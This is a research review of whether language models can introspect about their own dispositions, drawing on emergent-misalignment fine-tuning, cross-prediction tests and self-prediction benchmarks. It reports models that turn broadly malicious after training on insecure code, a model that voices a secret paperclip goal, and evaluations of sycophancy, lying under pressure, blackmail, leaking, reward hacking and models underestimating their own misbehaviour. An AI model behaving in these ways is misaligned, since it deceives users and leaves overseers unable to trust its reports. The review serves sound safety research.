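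Two details make this less decisive. Removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked learning in general rather than the adoption of a persona. The model's answers also did not show the contrast that inoculation prompting relies on. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Only a finer measure, the direction of the first training step, showed a small difference of the expected kind.

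There may also be more than one misaligned character. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a version of the open model Olmo 3.1 32B that they had trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a version trained on bad medical advice made the medical version more misaligned, although removing the medical version's own direction made it less so.

All of this concerns behaviour more directly than self-description. The misalignment score that Wang and colleagues used counts answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. It is reasonable to guess that the same features also determine what a model says about itself, but that needs its own test.

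### Is the model only playing a part?

If the Assistant is a character, a misaligned model might only be acting when it says "I am misaligned." *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared role-play with emergent misalignment. For role-play, Llama 3.3 70B took on 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five of them typical people of an era. Methods included fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character and Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on descriptions of itself written as the character. For emergent misalignment, the paper used versions of Llama and two Qwen models that harmful fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

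The researchers used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to tell true statements from false ones. They scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1, and measured how far each kind of training moved certain false statements towards 1. For the Darwin training, these were beliefs common in his time, such as that an ether carries light waves. For the misaligned models, they included denials of historical atrocities. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model kept defending the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to test whether the model would reason from it.

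| Llama 3.3 70B after | Shift of false statements towards "true" | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to play a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned role-players had learned their roles well enough to give their character's identity 98% of the time when asked. But when they spoke as Darwin, their activations still marked his mistakes as mistakes. The misaligned model had changed more deeply, even though only 6% of its answers to standard test questions counted as misaligned. Extending ordinary character training to match the length of the harmful fine-tuning did not produce an equally deep change. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's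 view of the world.

That is hard to explain if fine-tuning only changes the odds among ready-made characters, as one version of persona inference holds. Marks and colleagues can explain it more easily. They can say that a model playing Darwin is still the usual Assistant, pretending because a prompt asked it to, and the role-playing models did have such a prompt during the tests. Harmful fine-tuning changes the Assistant itself, and we would expect a changed Assistant to stand by what it says.

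The comparison is imperfect because believing in the ether and denying an atrocity are very different errors. The researchers also acknowledge that their probe may respond to how plausible or likely a statement is rather than to whether the model treats it as true. More importantly for self-reports, the study tested claims about the world, not about the model. A misaligned model might defend "I am misaligned" just as firmly, but that wouldn't show where the claim came from. People can also hold settled beliefs about themselves that they took from others.

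### What persona inference predicts

If self-descriptions come from characters, they should sometimes include details that belong to the character and have no basis in the model's training. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, what made it different from other assistants, and began its reply with a thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The prompt was leading, since the model had to supply a goal of some kind, but the one it supplied is the standard example in stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that the model's training would have encouraged such a goal.

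The account also implies that training a model to call itself misaligned should make its behaviour worse, because malicious characters describe themselves that way and the training is therefore evidence of malice. Tagade and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a copy that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The new model became misaligned at slightly higher rates than the one that wrote the reports, while self-reports from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. However, the increase was much larger in tests of what the model does as an agent than in tests of what it says, and a persona should affect both. The result may also be a case of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from its outputs even when the outputs have no visible connection to those traits.

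A cleaner test would train two models on the same insecure code and use inoculation prompting on one, so that its training prompts ask for insecure code. The two models should describe themselves differently, and an outsider who read the prompts should be able to predict which model would give which description.

### Where the account strains

The inverted-persona models, which give harmful answers but call themselves aligned, are the obvious difficulty. The worked example can accommodate them if the 0.02 is split between two malicious characters, an open villain at 0.002 and a hypocrite at 0.018 who does just as much harm but admits to being misaligned only 5% of the time. After five harmful examples, the model still gives harmful answers 53% of the time, as before, but the share of replies in which it calls itself misaligned rises only from 5% to 12%.

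A weakness of this repair is that it can explain almost any self-description, depending on how common one assumes hypocrites are. The account therefore predicts neither result unless someone works out, independently of the results, which characters a given dataset favours. Weckauff and colleagues similarly complain that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. Marks and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim the Assistant is a single consistent character.

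Sibling models, which share the same starting point and training data, pose another difficulty. If training followed Bayes' rule, siblings should end up with the same mixture of characters and the same self-description, because the likelihoods multiply and the order of the evidence makes no difference. But real training has chance elements, controlled by a number called the random seed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds for each, and scored their completions of unfinished sentences from 0 to 10 for alignment. Two very large models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the insecure and secure versions differed by 1.0 point with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.1 points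 with the other, which was.

This doesn't show that the siblings acquired different characters, because the gap went the same way both times and noise alone can make one result significant and another not. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives reason to suspect noise. In its experiments with various learning schedules, which set how fast a model learns at each stage of training, misalignment mostly depended on how closely the model had fitted its training data. Differences between the runs shrank as the researchers tested each model on more questions.

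Suppose sibling models do differ in behaviour, so that one is harmful and the other is not, and each describes itself correctly. Someone who had read the training data could not have predicted both descriptions, which would rule out the idea that a self-description reflects only what the data imply. But it wouldn't establish introspection, because chance could have given the siblings different characters, and each would then act and talk in character. Schreiber and Goldstein measured sentence completions, not self-ratings, so their results don't show whether siblings describe themselves correctly.

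Their results also raise a problem of timing, because in the worked example the malicious character grows stronger from the first harmful answer. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before any misalignment was detectable, and stopping early usually avoided it. Other evidence suggests that the change may begin before it shows in behaviour. The first training step in Nadaf's experiment already leaned slightly towards misaligned answers, and the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o became more active before the harmful answers appeared.

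Fine-tuning on the same data can also make one model take on a character without having that effect on another. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds by their archaic names, after which it answered other questions as though it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the effect was much weaker in an open model and not significant in the small Qwen3-8B. To predict a model's self-description, an outsider therefore needs to know something about the model as well as the data, such as which traits it has learned to associate.

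Harmful fine-tuning may also damage the range of characters a model can play. Costa and Vicente asked versions of Qwen3-235B to play 1,000 different people and compared the resulting activations. The activations varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, which may mean the characters had become harder to tell apart. A model could both adopt a darker Assistant character and lose distinctions between characters, and that loss would make its self-ratings less reliable whichever character it had settled on.

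Finally, some dispositions may not belong to the Assistant at all. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads would give the model a task it likes, and tails a request to help poison a city's water. Continuing the message as the user, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained model showed no such preference across variants of the test. The researchers think the Assistant's traits could be leaking into other voices, or the underlying model itself could have the preference. If the preference belongs to the underlying model, a model that answers questions about itself as the Assistant could describe that character perfectly and still leave the preference out.

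## Does a model predict itself better than another model trained on the same evidence?

A model that can read its own dispositions should predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information about it. Binder and colleagues tested this in October 2024 by teaching two models the same facts about one of them, then comparing how well each predicted that model's behaviour on new tasks. Both models learned the same facts, so these can't explain any advantage a model has in predicting itself. Researchers have since repeated this cross-prediction test in many forms, with conflicting results.

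### How the test works

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers. In one question, they told the model to suppose that it had received the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its response. In others, they asked whether the number it would add to a sequence was even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about properties because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and just complete the sentence. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the unfinished sentence in a separate conversation and compared its prediction with what it wrote.

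Models that had not been trained to predict themselves did little better than always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o, for example, was right 32.6% of the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about itself, taking the correct answers from its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4% on sets of prompts it had not trained on, though the questions still asked about the same kinds of property.

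The researchers call the model that has learned about itself M1. They then fine-tuned a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1. The self-prediction advantage is M1's accuracy about M1 minus M2's accuracy about M1. For Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, the accuracies on new tasks were:

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy about Llama 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
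| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama's advantage was 16.7 points, even though GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. GPT-4o's advantage was 12.8 points. The test has to run in both directions because one positive result could simply mean that M1 is better than M2 at this kind of puzzle. Suppose that accuracy is the sum of the predictor's general skill, the target's predictability, and a bonus that a model gets only when it predicts itself. The target's predictability cancels out of each advantage, which leaves:

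- Llama's advantage: (Llama's skill − GPT-4o's skill) + Llama's bonus = 16.7
- GPT-4o's advantage: (GPT-4o's skill − Llama's skill) + GPT-4o's bonus = 12.8

Adding the two lines cancels the skills and leaves 29.5 points for the two bonuses, an average of 14.75 each. Real accuracies may not add up this way, but a difference in skill can't easily produce a positive advantage in both directions.

Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behavior didn't close the gap. Its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

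The models also learned something about how likely the target's answers were, although their training examples gave only its most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it knows its own tendencies, it should predict "a" as the second character about 70% of the time. On questions of this type, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on itself, while cross-prediction training reduced the gap only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

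GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, and the researchers suspect it lacks the general ability the task requires.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating itself. A language model processes text in a series of layers. When someone asks for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", the earlier layers might produce "Fuji", just as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and later layers might then extract the "u". GPT-4o can't do this for Llama because it doesn't contain the machinery that determines which mountain Llama names. It can only learn general patterns in Llama's choices. The researchers didn't examine the models' internals to test this explanation.

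Self-simulation would explain why the models failed to predict their own longer answers. When asked for the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Each word of a story depends on the words before it, and a model can't work through hundreds of them while it processes a single question.

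Some of this ability may come from ordinary training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. Afterwards, the model could often name the right word when they asked what its first word would be, although it had never trained on that question. A natural reading is that fine-tuning linked each prompt to a word, and the model used that link both to answer the prompt and to predict its answer.

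The advantage disappeared when Binder and colleagues asked about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time. Both were far above the 50% baseline, so the behaviour was predictable.

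The tasks may differ in whether an outsider can learn a general tendency from examples. If Llama tends to give way on hard questions, for instance, GPT-4o can learn that rule and apply it to new questions, but no such rule gives the second letter of Llama's next sentence. Giving harmful advice is also a general tendency, so it is probably more like sycophancy than like the second-letter task. Binder and colleagues' negative result may therefore be a better guide to misaligned models than their positive ones.

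### Are models just good at predicting models like themselves?

The bonus in the calculation above includes anything that helps a model predict itself in particular, such as similarity. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that every model resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model. A model that is only good at predicting similar models could therefore appear to have privileged access. To separate privileged access from similarity, researchers need to compare the model with a near-copy.

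The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same OLMo 2 model that differed only in their random seed. They measured each model's grammatical knowledge directly by comparing the probabilities it gave to two sentences that differed in one word, only one of which was grammatical. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, a model's stated judgement should match its own probabilities more closely than it matches those of a near-copy.

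The models showed no advantage in predicting themselves. On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed most, the average correlation between a model's stated judgements and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The judgements correlated about as well with the probabilities of versions trained with different random seeds and of other models from the same family, and the correlation was only 0.03 lower for unrelated models. The more alike two models were, the better one's judgements matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, even for random strings of words with no right answer.

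This is limited evidence against introspection. With correlations this low, the statements carried little information about any model's probabilities, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers also tested models that had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models were poor at predicting themselves before such training too. But the study does expose a gap in the original test, which compared Llama with GPT-4o, a very different model. Nobody checked whether a near-copy of Llama, trained on the same facts, would have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

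*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to that check. The researchers trained several models to describe what kind of text triggers particular patterns of activations in Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received the pattern as though it were a word in its prompt. Models whose activations have a different size needed an extra component to convert the pattern first. The researchers gave the explainers two scores out of 100, one for how closely their descriptions of new features match existing reference descriptions, and one for how well a description of a complete activation predicts where similar activations occur.

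| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | Match with reference descriptions | Prediction from complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a converter trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, since the target did better than a much larger 70B model. But two close relatives of the target did about as well as the target on new features, and one matched it on complete activations. The 70B model also improved greatly with a better converter, so part of its disadvantage was that its activations are in a different format. The result is useful for reading models with few resources, but it is evidence of access shared by a family of models rather than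 access unique to one.

Sampling temperature is a less informative test. The models that Song, Lederman and colleagues tested judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. But temperature acts only after the network has scored the possible next words, so it affects the network's activations only through the words already chosen. A model that can't report its temperature might still be able to report a disposition that training has encoded in its weights.

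### Why later tests disagree

Three studies from 2026 test whether models can predict or explain their own decisions better than other models can. A fourth, by Naphade and colleagues, asked about ten models to predict themselves without training in self-prediction. The tasks included naming a later word in their next reply and predicting how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the researchers didn't control for similarity between models. This matters most in a task where a model writes clues to a secret word and a fresh copy has to guess it. A copy that shares the writer's associations will find the clues easier even if neither model introspects.

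In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its decisions help other models predict it. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers scored an explanation by the share of prediction errors it removed. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, removes a third of the errors and scores 33%.

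They then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families tested, by margins ranging from 1.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5. Some of this advantage could come from the private reasoning that many of these models write before answering, which the other model doesn't have access to. Gemma 3 doesn't write such reasoning but still had an advantage, though the smallest.

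The effect is small. The predictors were wrong roughly a third of the time without an explanation, so a gain of 1.7 to 4.3 points in the score amounts to about 0.5 to 1.5 points of plain accuracy. The outside explainers also had a much harder task than M2 did in the original test, because they saw only one of the target's decisions and M2 saw thousands. They may well have reached the same decision for their own reasons and explained those reasons instead of the target's.

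Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave the outsider far more to learn from. They collected unexpected behaviours that models showed in ordinary conversations and looked for prompt changes that removed them. Gemma 3 27B, asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), misstated the range of numbers it produces in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They turned such findings into yes-or-no questions about whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

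They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 23,944 of these questions about themselves, and trained a fresh copy of each on the same number about the other model. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. All four trained models approached or matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger Anthropic model that had no such training and saw only the conversation. For this type of question, another model may not need any training on the target to predict it.

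Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. When models predicted how often a change to the prompt would alter their answer, Qwen3-8B could predict Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour better than Llama itself could. In terms of the earlier calculation, the difference in skill was larger than any bonus for self-prediction. However, an own-model advantage did appear on the same task when Qwen3-8B was compared with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

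These results mostly fit a simple pattern: a model has an advantage when the answer depends on quirks that an outsider can't learn from examples, and loses it when general rules are enough. Second letters depend on such quirks, but a good observer of language models can often work out whether a misleading parameter name will cause a mistake. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for explanations of decisions, but their outsiders had almost nothing to learn from.

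Li and colleagues, however, found a self-prediction advantage when models predicted whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer, using the same pair of models for which Karvonen and colleagues found none. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that self-prediction advantages may be fragile, or that a model may need to learn the general rules before it can learn from its own internal signals. In the second case, the advantage would appear sooner with a narrow set of questions, because the rules take little training to learn.

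Training also complicates any test of this kind because it changes the model. The correct answers describe the model before training, so the more training changes it, the more the model is answering questions about a different model. Binder and colleagues reduced this problem by using the behaviour of the trained M1 as the target for M2. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions were no better.

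### What happens if the model is misaligned?

Under Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, the outsider has the model's training data. If the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the outsider would usually guess correctly that it is harmful. When the outsider is right, the model can't do better on the question "are you misaligned?"

A model might read its harmful disposition from its own internals and still fail the cross-prediction test, because another model trained on the same data can infer that disposition too. Similarly, a man who sleeps on a beach all afternoon can tell that he is sunburnt because his shoulders hurt, and a friend who knows where he was can tell without asking him. The friend's correct guess doesn't show that the man feels nothing. Passing the test would be evidence of privileged access, but a failure is consistent with reading a disposition, inferring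 a persona or repeating a stereotype.

Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models may describe their code as insecure without even making an inference, because pretraining text already links unsafe code with statements about producing dangerous code. Fine-tuning on unsafe code would then make those statements more likely. Another model pretrained on the same text would have learned the same link.

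The outsider might do better than the model. All six of the Qwen models that Weckauff and colleagues trained were harmful, but only three identified with the misaligned AI system. An outsider who called all six harmful after reading the data would score 100%, compared with 50% for the models' self-reports, so the self-prediction advantage would be −50 points. Nobody has run this comparison, and an outsider might hesitate to call a model harmful after reading data such as insecure code, where the harm is hidden. But a developer who has the training data may learn little more from asking the model than from reading the data.

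*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines privileged access as access to internal variables that behavioural analysis alone can't reliably recover. This standard is hard to apply to dispositions, because they are patterns in behaviour. Many people who question a model don't have its training data, but they can still recover a disposition by collecting enough answers. A self-report might give them the same information with fewer answers. Vaugrante and colleagues needed 3,200 answers to measure each model's harmfulness, whereas a self-rating takes one.

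Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a definition that takes this into account by comparing a model only with outsiders that use no more computation than it does. A fair comparison would then be with a model that reads two or three training examples, which takes about as much computation as answering a question about oneself. If those examples are openly bad medical advice, the outsider will still get the answer right. It will find the task harder if the harmful examples are rare or look innocent, which is when a true self-report would be most valuable.

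Putting a misaligned model through Binder and colleagues' training first wouldn't help. If researchers trained it on thousands of questions such as "would your answer to this be harmful?", with correct answers, the model would learn that its answers are often harmful, whether or not it had known before. That is the description whose source the researchers want to find.

### Comparing models that share the same training data

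If an outsider can learn everything that the training data imply about a model, a test of introspection needs facts that the data don't imply. Differences between sibling models can serve this purpose, because two models given the same training may behave differently if their random seeds differ. A model that correctly describes how it differs from its siblings must be using something other than the data.

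No published study appears to have tested this with misaligned models, so what follows is a proposal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained sibling models on insecure code but did not ask them about themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu compared seed variants, but on grammar and without harmful training. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) recommends comparing models that differ only in details such as the random seed or the order of the training examples, and trusting self-reports less if they vary. That advice suits siblings that behave alike, but when siblings behave differently, accurate self-reports should differ too.

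An ordinary accuracy score would be misleading here, as an invented example shows. Four siblings train on the same bad medical advice, and researchers measure how often each gives harmful answers to questions about money. They then compare two possible sets of self-estimates:

| Sibling | Harmful answers | Difference from the siblings' average | Self-estimate, case A | Self-estimate, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
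| 1 | 10% | −15 | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | −5 | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 30% | +5 | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | +15 | 25% | 50% |
| Average error | | | 10 points | 15 points |

The estimates in case A are closer to the truth on average, but every sibling gives the same number, and an outsider who knew what this kind of training usually does could have given it too. In case B, every sibling overestimates how harmful it is, but each correctly places itself relative to the others. When the researchers subtract the siblings' average from both the behaviour and the self-estimates, the remainders correlate at 0.99 in case B. In case A, no correlation can be calculated because the self-estimates don't vary. The subtraction removes whatever the siblings share, including the stereotype implied by the data and their beliefs about AI assistants in general.

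To check whether such a match could be luck, researchers can shuffle the self-estimates among the siblings and count how often a random pairing fits as well as the real one. Four siblings allow only 24 pairings, so even a perfect match has about a 4% probability of arising by chance. Eight siblings allow 40,320. The differences in behaviour also have to be real. If a model gives harmful answers 25% of the time and researchers ask it 300 separate questions, the measured rate will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points. With 50 questions the typical error is about 6 points, which could easily make identical siblings look different. If the siblings behave almost identically, the design can't test for introspection.

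The siblings' self-descriptions could still match their behaviour because chance gave them different personas. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the siblings how harmful they are on each topic instead of overall. Suppose sibling A gives harmful answers to 60% of medical questions and 20% of financial ones, while sibling B does so for 40% of each. Averaged across the two topics, both are harmful 40% of the time, so a general sense of being a villain would lead them to the same self-description. If A nevertheless describes itself as worse on medicine than on finance, and B describes itself as about equally bad on both, the strength of a single malicious persona can't explain the difference.

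The calculation subtracts each sibling's own average and each topic's average, then adds back the overall average, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. Sibling A's figure for medicine is 60 − 40 − 50 + 40 = +10, because A averages 40% across topics and the two siblings average 50% on medicine and 40% overall. A's figure for money is −10, and sibling B's figures are −10 for medicine and +10 for money. The self-estimates go through the same calculation, and the test is whether the two sets of differences match.

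A defender of persona inference could say that chance gave one sibling model the persona of a quack doctor and another that of an all-round crook. This would preserve the idea that a persona produces the self-description, but it would abandon the claim that an outsider can derive the persona from the training data. Without that claim, persona inference loses the prediction that usually distinguishes it from privileged access.

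The siblings should also have to predict themselves better than strong outside observers do. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report changes to their own processing, compares a self-report with the best of three observers that see only the model's visible output: an untrained copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a simple classifier trained on other outputs. The same standard would work here. Each observer could see a sample of a sibling's answers on some topics and predict its behaviour on the rest. A second sibling could serve as another observer, which would control for similarity much better than the original pairing of Llama with GPT-4o.

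The simple classifier is worth including because even a weak outside predictor can match a model on questions about its own internals. Ji-An and colleagues had models learn, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same labels, using only the model's representations of the input words before any processing, and the classifiers did as well as the models or better. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the most common label. The models had probably been classifying the text rather than reading their own activations.

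Small models may be unsuitable for the experiment. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to make choices that followed randomly generated preferences, then asked the models what those preferences were. All but the smallest described their choices better than chance even before this training, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs that it could report the random preferences. That ability also developed separately from the behaviour. Late in training, the model's descriptions became much more accurate while its choices improved only modestly. A null result from small or briefly trained siblings might therefore mean only that they had not yet learned to describe their behaviour.

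Even a clear positive result would not show how the siblings predict their own behavior. A sibling asked whether it gives worse advice on medicine than on money might simulate its replies to a few typical questions, without representing the disposition itself. If instead the siblings behaved differently but described themselves identically, their self-descriptions would reflect what they share, such as the training data and the starting model, and would contain no information specific to any one sibling.

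## Do models describe themselves or AI assistants in general?

A model's self-description could also come from knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave, which an outsider could have without seeing the model's training data or answers. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar measured how much of a self-description could come from this knowledge.

Six of the nine behavioural evaluations cover demographic bias, exam knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure, misuse of tools under pressure, and reward hacking, which here means picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. Two more use simulated airline customer service to measure how often the model breaks company policy and how often it passes the customer to a human. The last puts an AI agent in situations where it could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The 12 entries were six small and medium-sized models,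 plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, with and without written reasoning. None of the models had undergone harmful fine-tuning.

### A worked example: sycophancy in Llama 3.3 70B

In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama first answers a multiple-choice exam question. If it answers correctly, the user insists that another option is right, and the researchers record whether Llama gives way. They use 20 questions from each academic subject to measure how often Llama gives way in that subject.

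They then collect a prediction of each rate and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measurements, and 0 means they don't indicate which subjects are worse. The researchers chose their prompts using 34 subjects and scored the predictions on the other 23.

Given only a description of the situation, Llama predicted that it would give in to the user's objections 0% of the time in every subject. This prediction scores zero because it doesn't distinguish between subjects. When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions and objections, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The other models' average rates of giving in predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of +0.37, presumably because some subjects leave most assistants less sure of their answers.

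Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because 20 questions give only a rough estimate of each rate. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would achieve, for each model and evaluation. They dropped any combination with a ceiling below about 0.71, so that a weak result couldn't simply mean there was nothing measurable to predict.

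### Taking the model out of the question

Averaged over models and evaluations, the correlations were:

| Information given | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves | An outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | +0.19 | – | – | +0.28 |
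| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | – |

In the generic-subject control, the researchers showed the model the same test questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do instead of what it would do itself. If the model were drawing on information specific to itself, its predictions should have become less accurate, but they were at least as good. The descriptions still addressed the model as "you", so it might have simulated itself and reported the result as a fact about AI agents. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person, the model's predictions were equally accurate whether the question was about "you" or about AI assistants.

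The next control replaces the model's answers with the average of other models' answers about themselves. The average predicted the model's behaviour better than its own answers did, although averaging cancels out individual errors and so gives the group an advantage. A fairer comparison scores one model's answers against each model's behaviour in turn. Answers based on the exact questions correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of only +0.02.

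Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, served as an outside analyst to show what a reader could learn from a model's record alone. It predicted a model's behaviour from that model's measured rates better than the model itself did from the same rates. This could be because Claude is better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. These models predicted their own behaviour from their own records no better than they predicted other models' behaviour from those models' records.

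The average measured behaviour of the other models was the most accurate predictor, at +0.53. Blandfort and Pawar use it to separate behaviour that models share from behaviour particular to one model. They don't treat it as a score that self-prediction has to beat, because a model could know itself well without knowing how other models behave.

Models may still use some private information without knowing that it is about themselves. In an earlier round of tests, the researchers showed models exam questions and asked how another named model would do. The predictions correlated at +0.28 with the predicting model's own results and at only +0.21 with the named model's. Reading a question seems to engage the model's own way of answering it, which then influences its prediction about any model. The evidence for this effect is weak, because the same evaluation showed almost no self-advantage in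 the final test.

### How much was there to know?

A model can't show self-knowledge on an evaluation where all models behave alike. The researchers estimated the model-specific share of behaviour as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, so other models' behaviour leaves just over half of the measurable variation unexplained. This share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, because a model may be unable to report some of it.

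The share was about 0.04 for exam knowledge and 0.10 for reward hacking, so the lack of a self-advantage in those two evaluations means little. The share was about 0.97 for breaking airline policy, where models also predicted their own behavior poorly, scoring +0.11 even with the test material in view. But in that evaluation the model saw only the opening of a long conversation, and the final test covered just seven types of situation. Demographic bias is a better test, because the share was 0.76 and the model saw everything that mattered. The model's predictions about itself and about AI agents in general both scored +0.26 on that test.

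The researchers also checked whether a model's self-predictions helped predict its behaviour beyond what the other models' average behaviour could. When the models saw the exact questions, self-predictions added a correlation of +0.12, mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. This is the study's best hint of self-knowledge, though it could also result from a model reading the questions in a way that the other models' average doesn't capture.

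A defender of introspection could object that these tests require too much detail. A person may know that they give in too easily without knowing whether they do so more often about law than about chemistry. The researchers' evidence on overall levels partly answers this objection. Models' self-reports of sycophancy were on average 9 points too low, and replacing each one with the average of the other models' self-reports gave estimates that were 8 points too low. An ordinary model's estimate of how often it would misbehave is roughly the same as any other model's.

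On the four evaluations used for this comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The plausible range was −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. When shown the exact questions, the frontier models predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. The safest frontier models never misbehaved on some evaluations, so there was no misbehaviour to predict.

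### The flattering bias

Asking about "you" did change the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves about 15 points lower than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions in view, the gap was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than other AI agents. The table shows how far predictions made from a description alone were above or below the measured rates, in percentage points:

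| Behaviour | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking and similar acts | −33 | −17 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Correct exam answers | −8 | −15 |

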